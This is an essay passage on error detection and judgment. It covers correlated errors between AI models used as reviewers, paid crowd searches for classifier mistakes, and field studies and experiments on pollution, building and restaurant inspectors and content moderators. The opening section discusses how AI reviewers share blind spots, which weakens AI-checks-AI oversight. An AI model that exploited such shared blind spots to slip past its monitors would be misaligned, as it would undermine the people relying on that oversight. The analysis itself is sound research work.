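*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Here *r* is the correlation between their errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of AI models that judge the same statements. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two independent reviewers would both miss 0.5% of bad cases. If the weaker reviewer also missed every case the better one missed, they would both miss 5%. At a correlation of 0.25, the average Gorbett and colleagues found between models' answers, they would both miss about 2.1%, four times the independent figure.

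Choosing a reviewer from a different developer may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between models' errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest comes from how often each model is wrong on its own. A more accurate reviewer may therefore help more than a less similar one, at least on the kinds of error that people already know how to test for.

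Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. For *n* reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent reviewers is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. By the same formula, an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten open-weight models, which still makes them equivalent to only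 about 3.5 independent ones.

Better models will not necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so fewer may go undetected overall, but agreement between two models becomes weaker evidence that both are right.

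These studies used questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often models share a blind spot for something new. Assuming that models share fewer blind spots in those cases would be optimistic. Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. For example, two models that both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must both be wrong about something. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers look the same as agreement on a true one.

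A human reviewer is more likely to make different mistakes, but only if she has different information. If she reads a model's summary of a case instead of the case itself, she is again judging *m(x)*, and she can't see what the model left out either.

### Paying people to beat the machine

Checking pages at random is a slow way to find a classifier's rare errors. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost illustrate this in *Beat the Machine* with hate speech, which they put at less than 0.1% of web pages. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a person checking at random will read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it missed. Those pages will also include about 1,000 harmless ones that it wrongly flagged.

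A common shortcut is to send people the cases the model is least certain about. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains that this misses the cases where the model is confident and wrong, because no person reviews them.

In 2011 Attenberg and colleagues paid people to look for failures nobody had listed. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to find web pages that would fool a hate speech classifier or an adult content classifier. Workers received a cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for an error, with higher pay when the classifier had been more confident. Trusted judges decided whether each page really was an error. An earlier version had paid the same for any mistake, and workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, since those were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting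 random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set separate tasks for finding harmless pages that the classifier flagged and harmful pages that it missed.

For comparison, people also checked a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores, which finds more errors than a plain random sample. For adult content, the classifier had misjudged 16% of the sampled pages and more than 25% of the pages workers submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. The comparison somewhat favors the workers, because they could see the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page. More tellingly, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors the workers found, whereas it had been close to the right answer in most of the errors in the comparison sample. The workers' finds also seemed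 to form coherent groups that the classifier had missed completely.

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a similar public contest that Google later sponsored for image recognition. Participants had incentives to find photographs that the models misclassified.

A search like this shows that people with a reason to look can find whole groups of errors that would otherwise go unnoticed because the machine is confident in its answers. It doesn't show how common an error is, since the workers look wherever they expect to win. Still, the workers knew they were looking for hate speech or adult content. They could discover a kind the designers had overlooked, such as hatred of dwarves, which the researchers mention as a real case, but they couldn't have earned 50 cents for a page that was harmful in a way the judges had no category for.

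## What field studies found inspectors and moderators doing

Several researchers have accompanied inspectors, or interviewed inspectors and content moderators at length, to learn how they decide. The researchers mostly describe people interpreting rules, but they also describe inspectors picking up cues, combining weak signs, judging what is normal for a place and choosing where to look. Clear cases of someone noticing a problem that was on no list are much rarer. A researcher accompanying an inspector can see that the inspector is using judgment, but can seldom tell whether the judgment is right.

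### Deciding what counts as pollution

In *Environment and Enforcement*, Hawkins (1984) describes the water pollution officers of two regional water authorities in England, whom he observed for at least two years. In practice, a discharge became "pollution" when an officer decided that somebody had to do something about it, and Hawkins calls pollution "an organizational and moral rather than a legal construct". The law itself left the officers little to interpret, since under a 1951 Act anyone who discharged into a watercourse without the authority's consent was liable, even if they meant no harm.

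*Compliance Without Coercion* (Reiss, 1985), a review of the book, lists what the officers considered in these decisions. They sympathised with family farms, which were mostly modest businesses and often faced expensive repairs. Where a site didn't suit the best controls, they accepted a plan that let more pollution through. They expected companies to do better if they could, unless the cost would put them too far behind their competitors. They also knew that in a large organisation, something can end up in the river because a supervisor forgets to pass on an instruction or a temporary worker is filling in for someone on holiday. So they put up with some pollution, provided it stayed within tolerable limits, didn't attract public attention and didn't encourage the polluter to do it again.

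A meter in the river would measure the discharge but none of these considerations, some of which are more worth keeping than others. Knowing that a spill happened because of a holiday replacement helps an officer predict whether it will happen again. Sympathy for small farms is a policy, which an authority could adopt openly and write into its software. Tolerating pollution because the public won't notice it is hard to defend, since some of the worst pollutants are invisible. *Policing Pollution* (1982), a study of the officers who controlled what traders put into public sewers, describes a similar mixture of influences, including officers' own attitudes to the traders' compliance costs and to the harm pollution did to everyone else.

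Some of the officers' knowledge of each site was written into its discharge licence. The authorities had no general standard for discharges and negotiated a separate licence with each polluter, based on what was feasible there. A sensor that checks a discharge against such a licence relies on the knowledge of whoever negotiated it, at least until the factory changes its process.

The officers preferred to bargain, and Hawkins found that they prosecuted only as a last resort. Because the penalties were light and the legal machinery was slow, they also bluffed, exaggerating how likely and how severe a penalty would be. Reiss points out that a polluter who knew the true odds might well have chosen to break the law, and he warns that officials with weak powers tend to misuse the authority they have. An automated system with a published threshold and a fixed fine leaves no room for bluffing. If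 a regulator replaces such officers with sensors but leaves the penalties unchanged, polluters may find it cheaper to ignore the system than to comply. Reiss calls the officers' methods "reasonably effective" but gives no measurements of the rivers to support this.

### The cost of going by the book

In *Going by the Book* (1982), Bardach and Kagan examined what happens when inspectors in the United States have less freedom, drawing on interviews with agency officials and regulated businesses across many kinds of regulation. They concluded that American methods often produce "regulatory unreasonableness" and that flexible enforcement succeeds more often than legalistic enforcement. They compared a good inspector to a good police officer, who knows the technical side of the job and can settle a dispute before it turns into a fight.

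*Reconsidering Accountability for Environmental Inspectors* (Pautz, 2011) gives an example of flexible enforcement. An inspector took over inspections of a landfill with a bad record and spent about a year working through its problems with the staff. The site then complied for several years. After unusually heavy rain, she found serious erosion that put the landfill in breach. Strict procedure called for a citation, but she pointed out the damage, which the operators already knew about, told them to repair it and said she would be back in a week.

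She based her decision on the erosion, the weather and the site's recent history. A machine could probably do the same with a drone survey, rainfall data and the inspection file. It would be harder to replace what she learned from the staff, who told her more about their difficulties as they came to trust her. No instrument records what people volunteer, and they may stop volunteering it if every admission automatically becomes a violation.

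The same trust worries people who study regulation, because an inspector on good terms with a company may start to serve its interests. Pautz thinks this fear is exaggerated and cites a growing literature that agrees with her. However, much of the evidence for flexible inspection comes from people who benefit from it. The businesses that Bardach and Kagan interviewed had reason to prefer inspectors who would overlook things, and Pautz's evidence comes from inspectors, who wanted more freedom.

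Pautz interviewed 34 environmental inspectors in Virginia and Ohio. She found that their agencies judged them by how many inspections they completed, how efficiently they entered data and how soon they turned in their reports. These measures kept them at their desks, ensuring what she calls "compliance by computer", when they wanted to be out at the sites. An inspector might be responsible for 20 or 30 facilities or for several hundred, and might have to understand a cigarette factory, a scrap yard and a dry cleaner. Someone with several hundred facilities can hardly know how each of them normally sounds and smells. A sensor that stays on one of those sites all year may record more about what is normal there than the inspector can learn, though only about whatever it measures.

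### Reading a building from the street

Bartram's book *Stacked Decks* (2022) draws on her study of Chicago's building inspectors. She worked for eight months as an intern in the city's buildings department, interviewed 20 inspectors and accompanied six of them on more than 60 inspections, mostly in 2016 and 2017. She watched over 100 cases in housing court, where inspectors testify as expert witnesses. She also analysed almost a million violations that inspectors recorded between 2006 and 2015.

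The inspectors Bartram followed responded to complaints from the public and usually arrived unannounced. On 70% of the inspections she observed, they met neither an owner nor a resident, so they had to rely on the building's appearance. An inspector she calls Eddie slowed his car beside a house with scorched brickwork and boarded-up windows and said that someone was living there. Bartram couldn't see anyone, but Eddie had noticed half-open drapes in one of the windows. Another inspector looked for footprints and dog tracks in the snow before entering a vacant building, because squatters had attacked or robbed some of his colleagues. Bill, who had cited nothing in the block of three flats, checked the glass in the doors of old buildings because he knew that landlords often replace broken fire-rated glass with ordinary glass.

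Most of these cues are easy to describe once somebody has asked, so they are tacit only in Collins's relational sense. Some are also less reliable than the records available. The city requires landlords to put up a sign with their contact details, and an inspector called Nick knew that they often don't. When he saw a new sign on an old building, he concluded that an earlier inspection had forced the owner to put it up. He gave one such owner little time between court dates because he assumed the owner had already been warned. The inference was clever, but the city's public database of violations and court actions would have been a more reliable way to find out.

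The inspectors also used the outside of a building to decide how hard to look inside. Bill called it his "number one indicator". If the exterior was clean and well maintained, he dealt with the complaint and left. His colleague Malcolm knocked on only a few doors if a building was generally in good shape, but looked at everything if it wasn't. This saves time and may be right on average, but it tends to confirm itself because inspectors find more problems where they look harder. A third inspector, Keith, admitted he had been fooled by houses that looked very nice from outside but were deep in excrement indoors.

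Occasionally Bartram saw an inference fail. Eddie took open doors and broken locks as signs of crime and would suggest that she wait in the car. Once he came back grinning sheepishly after finding that a tenant had propped the door open to move out. Usually nobody could check the inspectors' assumptions unless the inspectors met the residents or the case went to court. Nobody tested Nick's belief that porches built by Eastern Europeans are good because "Eastern Europeans do really good work". Nick probably saw this as knowledge from experience, like his knowledge of signs.

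Knowing what is normal can also lower an inspector's standards. Bill told Bartram that an outsider might find a building in a distressed neighbourhood horrific, while he would think it wasn't so bad because it had walls, a roof, heat and hot water. This standard helps him concentrate on the buildings that might kill someone, but it also means tenants in poor areas have to put up with conditions that might alarm an inspector who had worked only in rich ones.

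### Going easy and going after

Bartram's analysis of the 259 building code provisions that inspectors had used suggests that the code often depends on their judgment. About 36% of the provisions call for a judgment of quality, such as whether a place is sanitary, rather than something closer to a measurement, such as the height of a wall. The provisions that call for a judgment of quality account for 60% of the violations that inspectors recorded. Keith, however, told Bartram that the code was "basically black and white" and that something was either broken or it wasn't.

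Inspectors used their discretion to judge who was to blame. In *Interview with 2018 CUSS Student Paper Award Recipient Robin Bartram* (Galindez and Schmidt, 2019), Bartram explains that inspectors cared less about how disorderly a building looked than about the effort or neglect behind it. A broken window could reflect a landlord's greed or a pensioner's poverty. Eddie, an inspector, described a house with hanging gutters and broken windows where a poor old woman lived with her troublesome grandchildren. If the heat and hot water worked and there were two exits, he wouldn't write her up, because "No one's gonna die there".

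A camera could detect the broken window, but handling the case as Eddie did would also require knowing who owned the house and what they could afford. Property and tax records might provide some of that information. It is less clear whether a city should want to replicate his approach, since Bartram found that the inspectors' good intentions tended to backfire.

To estimate the effects on tenants, Bartram compared the rents of 13,290 homes that landlords had let twice between 2010 and 2015. Ten additional repaired violations were associated with a rent about 5% higher the second time. She gives the example of a building where the inspector, Eddie, was furious to find mouldy ceilings, sparking outlets and a dangerous porch. He recorded 29 violations and told the tenants he would pray for their landlord to go to "landlord hell". The rent was $750 a month. Bartram's model predicts that it would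 rise to $774 by the following year if the landlord repaired nothing, and to $898 if the landlord repaired everything.

To measure the effect on homeowners, Bartram compared the prices of 7,157 homes that sold twice in the same period. Ten additional unrepaired violations were associated with a price about 3% lower, and the effect was larger for cheaper homes. Inspectors who went easy on a struggling owner often recorded violations but didn't insist on repairs. The violations then stayed on the city's records, where buyers could find them, and Illinois law requires sellers to disclose them. Nick, an inspector, didn't want to add to the troubles of one homeowner who wanted to sell, so he recorded 26 violations without insisting on repairs. The model's estimate is that this cost her about $58,000.

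These estimates are less damning than they sound. The tenants would be paying more, but for a building with a safe porch and working electricity. Landlords who repair violations may also make other improvements that raise the rent, and Bartram's only control for renovation was a change in the number of rooms. Bartram also acknowledges that repairing all 26 violations might have cost the homeowner more than she lost on the sale. Still, an inspector who spares an owner sees the owner's gratitude and has no reason to look up the sale price three years later. Inspectors could learn about rent increases more easily, because landlords talked openly in housing court about passing on the cost of repairs.

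*Stacked decks* (Ela, 2024), a review of the book, describes two further ways in which leniency failed. Inspectors thought homeowners in communities of colour were unfairly disadvantaged, but they still cited more buildings there than in White neighbourhoods because the housing was in worse condition. And when inspectors and courts gave an owner extra time for repairs, the prolonged case became a punishment in itself. Bartram calls the inspectors' efforts "stabs at justice" and the policies that defeat them "justice blockers".

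A stricter or more consistent inspector wouldn't necessarily do better. If Bartram's estimates are right, a machine that recorded every violation in Chicago would raise rents wherever landlords made the repairs and lower home prices wherever homeowners didn't. The remedies she proposes, which include rent control, housing vouchers and quicker court procedures, would change little about the inspectors. She has also argued in the *South Side Weekly* for widespread repair subsidies. So the Chicago evidence doesn't support either keeping or removing inspectors' discretion for the sake of fairness.

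### Experts who kept their notes to themselves

An agency might try to preserve its inspectors' judgment by putting it into software before they leave. *Transforming Dead Knowledge into Living Help* (Karsten, 2024) describes such an attempt at the Danish Institute of Fire and Security Technology, which advises on fire safety, tests products and inspects fire installations. Karsten worked at the institute while she studied it, from April 2017 to January 2019, and did 40 interviews there and among its partners. Most of the people she describes were not inspectors but consultants who assess building designs, which is closely related work.

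They told her that people who have seen more know better when to follow the fire rules and when to deviate from them. The institute wanted to make this expertise available to architects and began developing two tools. Lookup was a searchable version of the fire safety chapters of the Danish building code, where users could share notes and make checklists. Plugin was to work inside architects' drawing software and assess whether a simple design was safe enough.

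When the team showed Lookup to a group of architects, the architects asked for the interpretation it left out. They could already find the regulations, but they couldn't tell what the regulations required of a particular building. "We need someone who can interpret all the bullshit for us," one of them said. Another wanted lists of everything that applied to a hotel or to housing, and was annoyed to hear that he would have to compile them himself. The fire safety experts wouldn't supply the lists. About a year later, the institute dropped both tools because too few people there believed they would succeed.

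The experts gave several reasons for holding back. They said each building had to be assessed as a whole, in its own context, so advice that was right for one hotel might be dangerous in another. They feared clients would hold them responsible if someone misused a list. They also worried about "cannibalization", meaning the tools would take away their work. A colleague who had written notes in the rulebook was alarmed that clients might see these notes, which contained "stuff that only I understand".

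Only the argument about context implies that the knowledge can't be written down. It may well be correct, but nobody tested it, for instance by giving architects a list and having experts check the resulting designs. The other reasons concern knowledge that people could share but preferred not to, and in the case of the private notes, they had already written it down. This knowledge was relational, but asking for it wasn't enough. An agency that asks its inspectors to help train their replacement should expect similar caution. Karsten, who developed the tools with these colleagues, is sympathetic to them and regards their mixed feelings as the main reason the projects stalled.

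### What moderators bring to a post

Content moderators inspect posts instead of places, so they can't use smell or touch. The knowledge they can contribute is mostly about what people mean. For *Behind the Screen* (2019), Sarah T. Roberts interviewed moderators in places including Silicon Valley, rural Iowa, Canada, Mexico, the Philippines and India. LSE's *Book Review* (2019) reports that she found four basic kinds of workplace: social media companies, small specialist firms, call centres and websites that pay for tiny tasks. By the time the book came out, more than 100,000 people did this work commercially, according to the Social Science Research Council.

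According to getAbstract's summary of the book, moderators needed to know the company's rules and the laws of particular countries, understand languages and cultures, and decide quickly. An invented example shows why the rules weren't enough. Someone replies to members of an ethnic minority in a small town with the words "your bus leaves on Friday". No word in the message is offensive, and a company's rules wouldn't list the phrase. A moderator from the area would recognise the threat if she knew that a local politician had been promising to bus the minority out of town, that the election was on Thursday and that his supporters had turned the phrase into a joke.

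The moderator combines several weak signs and compares the message with how local people normally talk. This is collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, because she learned it by living among the people who use the phrase. A moderator in another country would probably let the same post through, however good her English was. Companies that send posts to distant call centres may therefore lose this knowledge even if they still employ human moderators.

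Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, explains that automated tools at that time relied on measurable features that tended to accompany a problem, not on meaning. A tool for finding pornography searched for large, continuous areas of skin colour, so it detected nakedness rather than pornography, and sunsets could trigger it by mistake. Engineers at Twitter noticed that much of the harassment users reported resembled spam, with new accounts sending rapid, repeated messages that nobody answered. They could detect that pattern, but Gillespie suspects that their success gave the company a false sense of security while many other forms of harassment continued.

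Context caused similar trouble. The same violent video can be propaganda when an extremist group posts it and news when a journalist does. A tool that only recognises copies of the video treats both posts alike. Gillespie concluded that judging whether something is offensive required an interpretive leap that algorithms couldn't make. That no longer describes AI accurately, since language models can now read a message together with the conversation around it and explain a lot of slang. But they would still need to have come across the joke about the bus, and a week-old phrase from one small town may not appear in anything they have read.

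### How a new pattern gets onto the list

Noticing something new helps other people only if they hear about it. Gillespie describes a case in which a person's discovery spreads very effectively. PhotoDNA, a tool Microsoft introduced in 2009, converts an image into a string of numbers that works like a fingerprint. Social media companies compare the fingerprint of every picture users upload with an American non-profit's database of known child abuse images. The tool recognises copies, even if their size or brightness has changed, but not new images. For a new image to enter the database, a company has to find it and pass it to the non-profit, where people examine it. Every company using the database can then block the image automatically.

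One person's judgment can stop thousands of copies of an image this way. Without these people, the tool would still block every image already added, but nobody would add new ones.

Each time moderators remove or keep a post, they also create an example that a company can use to train a classifier. Gillespie objected that a classifier trained this way reproduces the distinctions people have already made, which he called "fundamentally conservative". It will probably be less prepared for new kinds of posts. More examples don't necessarily help, because they may all be similar, and they can't include anything that people started doing after the company collected them. He therefore expected that companies would always need people to identify new forms of hate and harassment, and could use those people's decisions to update the tools.

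Both routes work best when the moderator can put the post into an existing category. If she thinks the message about the bus is a threat, she can remove it as one, and the classifier gets one more example. If she has discovered a kind of harm with no category, she has to tell somebody who can change the rules. How easily she can do that probably depends on where she works. A moderator inside the company might be able to walk over to the people who write its policies, but someone paid a few cents per picture through a website may have no one to tell.

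Bartram found that Chicago's building code has a provision about carpets but none about hardwood floors, and that inspectors could cite a dangerous hardwood floor under a general provision about floors. A broad provision like this lets inspectors act on problems the drafters didn't foresee, without waiting for the code to be revised. An agency could give a language model the same provision to apply, but it would be much harder to give it to a system that only compares readings with thresholds.

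### When there was little judgment left to lose

Many moderators had little chance to use what they knew. The Social Science Research Council notes that they sometimes dealt with thousands of items a day. A moderator who gets through 2,000 items in an eight-hour shift without a break has about 14 seconds for each. That may be enough time to recognise a familiar insult, but not to look up a local election.

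An essay in the magazine Logic calls moderation on large platforms "industrial, not artisanal". It argues that a company with enormous numbers of users never meets a truly unusual case. For any post a moderator finds strange, hundreds of others are identical and thousands are similar, so the company needs a policy for all of them rather than a wise decision about one. This is a good reason for scripts. If two moderators treat identical posts differently, users will reasonably complain of unfairness. Gillespie mentions that companies automatically detected copies of posts they had already removed, partly because a moderator who saw the same post again might decide differently. The companies regarded such differences as errors, and often they probably were.

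A former Facebook moderator, quoted in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter about misinformation, described having to watch each disturbing video to the end and "determine exactly where a policy is violated". This demanding task consists of matching a video to a clause in a rulebook, which is the kind of work software is best placed to take over. The newsletter also reports allegations that contractors in developing countries imposed punishing performance targets.

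The work could also damage the judgment it depended on. According to RMIT, 140 former moderators at one firm were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. At another, some became addicted to graphic content, and others moved towards extreme views because of the hate speech and misinformation they read every day. Reading thousands of conspiracy theories presumably helps a moderator recognise one faster, but it can also make her more likely to believe it. Meta lets its reviewers blur images and remove the colour to reduce distress, but this also removes some of the detail they might need.

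All this limits how much a company loses when it replaces these workers with AI, as several companies have been doing. But workers who lose discretion to quotas still have their tacit knowledge. The moderator who knows about the bus may recognise the threat in two seconds, and she can act on it within her 14 seconds if she has a category to put it in or a button that sends the post to someone with more time. If she has neither, the company had already lost the use of her knowledge before it bought any AI, because of how it designed her job.

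Inspectors can face the same pressure. Pautz's interviewees spent time entering data that they wanted to spend at landfills, and Toffel (2017) found that food safety inspectors cite fewer violations as the day goes on. A fair comparison would therefore measure a new monitoring system against inspectors and moderators working under their actual caseloads and quotas. It should also consider what the same people could do with more time, since an agency or company that is already reorganising the work could give them more.

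## How inspectors' judgment performs in experiments

To test inspectors' judgment, researchers have compared the sites officials chose with sites drawn at random or ranked by a computer, and have sent several inspectors to the same bridge or kitchen. In these studies, judgment did better than chance but worse than a simple average of old records, and it varied a good deal from one inspector to the next.

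### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has strict pollution limits and too few people to enforce them. Its Pollution Control Board regulates more than 20,000 plants and was inspecting the most polluting kinds about half as often as its rules required. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the board at 960 plants of these kinds.

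For about two years, half of the plants got only the inspections that officials chose to make. The other half also got extra inspections from new teams, which received a random list of plants each morning. The teams' reports went into the usual files, and the officials who decided on penalties didn't know which half a plant belonged to.

In the experiment described in a working paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), untreated plants had an average of 1.40 inspections a year, while treated plants, which were assigned extra inspections, had 3.24. In the first year, inspectors found roughly twice as many treated as untreated plants over the legal limit, but almost the same number at more than five times the limit (35 treated and 33 untreated). At the end, independent surveyors measured emissions at both groups. Among untreated plants, 61% of readings were within the limit, and the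 extra inspections raised this by 3.6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about 9% of the time. Average pollution didn't fall by a statistically significant amount.

Duflo and colleagues think the board already knew about most of the extreme polluters. It saves its expensive penalties, such as having a plant's electricity cut off, mainly for them. The random visits turned up many ordinary violators, who usually received nothing worse than a citation. The board may also have been too lenient with ordinary violators for extra inspections to matter much, whoever chose the plants. When surveyed, the treated plants reported less than half of the actual increase in inspections, so a longer programme might have worried them more.

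### Where the threefold estimate comes from

The experiment both added inspections and took away officials' choice of where to make them. No group of plants received extra inspections at the officials' discretion, so to separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model of how plants and officials behave, which they explain in their *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018).

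The researchers first estimated the cost to a plant of being caught. After a bad inspection, a plant can install equipment, at an average cost of $17,000, or ignore the board and risk closure. Using the board's files on thousands of these exchanges, the researchers inferred how costly plants expected the penalties to be from how readily they installed equipment in different circumstances. This gives an expected penalty, *V*(*P*), for a plant whose inspection reveals pollution *P*.

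A plant also has to decide whether to run and maintain its equipment. In the model, it does so if

*c* < *N* × (*V*(*P*) − *V*(*P′*))

where *c* is the yearly cost, *N* is the number of inspections the plant expects in a year, and *P′* is its lower pollution with the equipment running. To take invented figures, suppose the equipment costs $3,000 a year to run and reduces the expected penalty by $1,000 per inspection. A plant that expects one inspection won't bother, but a plant that expects four will. The researchers estimate that running the equipment roughly halves a plant's pollution, so persuading a very dirty plant to do it removes more pollution than persuading a fairly clean one.

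Next, they estimated how much officials know. The model splits each plant's pollution into parts:

log *P* = known characteristics + effect of running the equipment + *u*₁ + *u*₂

Officials can see *u*₁ but not *u*₂, so only *u*₁ can attract inspections. If plants that are dirtier than their known characteristics suggest also get more inspections, officials must be seeing some of that extra pollution, and the strength of the link shows how much. Because officials visit dirty plants more often, a simple comparison would make inspections look as if they caused pollution. The researchers therefore needed the random visits, which created differences in inspection that were unrelated to how dirty a plant was.

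In a simulation that held the total number of inspections fixed, inspections assigned by the officials' own rule caused "three times more abatement" than inspections assigned at random. Under the officials' rule, half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expect to be dirtiest may get ten.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Nobody observed the two rules side by side, and the figure depends on the assumption that plants weigh costs roughly as the equation describes. The 2014 version used a different model and a different measure, the average cost an inspection imposed on a plant. That cost was $2,650 in the untreated group, where officials chose most of the visits, and $1,340 in the treated group, so by this measure discretion about doubled the cost of an inspection to a plant.

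### How much the officials knew

The discretion in this experiment belonged mostly to regional officers, who decide where to send the teams. The engineers and scientists who visit the plants neither choose them nor decide on penalties. So the estimate measures how well an agency chooses its targets, not how well an inspector sees, hears or smells once she is there. Some inspections also take no judgment to schedule, and a computer could do it from the files. About 30% of the board's inspections take place because a plant is applying for or renewing a licence, and others follow complaints from the public.

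One result does suggest that officers know things their own measurements don't contain. The surveyors' readings at the end of the experiment never went to the board. Yet over the following year, untreated plants with readings at least five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections than plants within the limit, against an average of 1.39. The estimate is imprecise, but the researchers controlled for each plant's size, industry, recent penalties and latest readings from the board. Officers may have remembered an evasive manager or a bad smell at the gate, but a neighbour's written complaint would have had the same effect, and the researchers can't distinguish these explanations from this comparison.

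Officers could see less than 2% of the variation in log pollution that a plant's region and audit status left unexplained. This figure comes from comparing variances, the squares of the standard deviations, which were 0.11 for the part officers could see and 0.87 for the part they couldn't. Some of the rest is probably day-to-day change that nobody could have foreseen. The result hardly changed when the researchers changed the values they had assumed elsewhere in the model.

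The inequality above helps explain how such poor information could be worth a factor of three. Ten inspections at a single plant will probably persuade it to run its equipment, while one inspection at each of ten plants may persuade none of them. When a regulator in the model knows very little, its best policy is to concentrate inspections on the few plants that look dirtiest. Some of the gain may therefore come from the concentration itself, and officers might have achieved part of it by choosing ten plants at random and inspecting them repeatedly.

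Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Their evidence supports letting officers choose which plants to inspect when the alternative is choosing blindly, but an agency with pollution sensors would have data to guide its choice.

### A ranking for Boston's restaurants

A city that buys inspection software is more likely to choose between its inspectors' judgment and a ranking based on past records. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in a large American city, which an earlier version, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), identifies as Boston.

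For eight weeks in early 2016, Boston's restaurant inspectors ranked the places they intended to visit next. The city added restaurants from two computer rankings. One averaged the violations inspectors had found at each restaurant. The other used a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, and drew on the same records plus reviews and other data from Yelp. The city gave each inspector a shuffled list and asked them to work down it. It told inspectors that it had used data to choose the additional restaurants, but didn't mention algorithms.

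The researchers scored each inspection by the severity of its violations, with 1 point for a minor violation, 2 for a critical one and 5 for one that risks food poisoning, such as poor refrigeration. The table shows restaurants that ranked in the top 20 under at least one method.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Share inspectors visited | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
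| Past violations only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Past violations and Yelp only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

On these figures, the computer's picks scored over 70% higher than the inspectors' picks, though Glaeser and colleagues more cautiously put the gain at over 50%. Adding Yelp data made no detectable difference, but the sample was too small to rule one out. Nearly all the inspectors favoured their own picks over the computer's.

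The researchers looked for good reasons inspectors might have had to override the rankings. Inspectors said the computer ignored distance, but one of its picks was often closer to them than the restaurant they went to next. Their choices made no significant difference to how long restaurants had been waiting for an inspection, and they didn't concentrate on more serious violations or more popular restaurants. They may have been following rules of thumb. The restaurants they ranked were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 for the two computer rankings, and people involved in the trial said that inspectors expected trouble at older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. In the final version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the rankings partly for the sake of other objectives, "but without substantially improving on them overall".

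Inspectors' opinions also seem to have added little to the information in the records. Restaurants that placed high in both computer rankings averaged about 14.9 points when inspectors had left them off their own lists and 15.8 when inspectors had chosen them too, a difference well within the margin of error.

The study also has a selective labels problem, because nobody knows what inspectors would have found in the restaurants they skipped. If they visited only the suggested restaurants that looked suspect to them, some of the computer's apparent success would be due to their judgment. The researchers checked and found that inspectors hadn't mainly visited the computer's highest-ranked picks. But a restaurant's rank within the top 20 didn't predict its violations, so this check can't rule out that inspectors chose restaurants using information the computer didn't have.

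It is also unclear how much the inspectors were trying to predict violations. The city asked them for the order in which they planned to visit restaurants, and relied on their standing instructions to put risky ones first. According to the 2019 version, the results don't imply that inspectors decide badly, since they may also care about fairness. It reports that both computer rankings were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, which some inspection departments would object to.

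Boston gave up the rankings after a few years. The published version of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* reports interviews with 55 inspection departments, all of which left inspectors considerable authority over where to go. One manager, quoted in the draft, said that inspectors know to visit restaurants near a baseball stadium just before the season starts, which software might not take into account. This local knowledge is useful, but it is also relational in Collins's sense, since a programmer who heard it could quickly add the baseball schedule to the software.

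The results from Gujarat and Boston are compatible. The same person could easily do better than chance, as officials in Gujarat did, and worse than an average of their department's past findings, as inspectors in Boston did. The Boston trial also left out complaints and repeat visits, where an inspector has fresh information that an average of old results would lack.

### Several inspectors, one bridge or kitchen

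The Boston rankings depended on earlier inspectors' records, so it matters how consistently inspectors judge what they observe. A verdict can reflect the real condition of the place, but also how strict the inspector usually is and how she happens to be judging that day.

The United States began inspecting all its highway bridges regularly after the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed in 1967, killing 46 people. *Studying the Reliability of Bridge Inspection* (Phares, Rolander and colleagues, 2000) traces the collapse to the fracture of a single eyebar, one of the steel links that held the bridge up. Inspectors rely mainly on their eyes, but for three decades nobody comprehensively studied how reliable visual inspection was. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) then had state inspectors carry out ten tasks at seven test bridges. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*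 (Moore, Phares and colleagues, 2001) describes the trial.

In one experiment, 49 inspectors from 25 states between them gave each part of a bridge four or five different condition ratings on a scale from 0 to 9, according to UTRC, a university transport research centre. A single outlying inspector is enough to add another rating, so most of the ratings may have been fairly close. Inspectors did worse in the more detailed inspections. They usually noted widespread defects but were unlikely to detect local ones such as cracks. When teams surveyed a bridge deck for places where the concrete had separated into layers, few described its condition accurately. These results are more informative than the disagreement over ratings, because inspectors who agree with one another can still all miss a defect.

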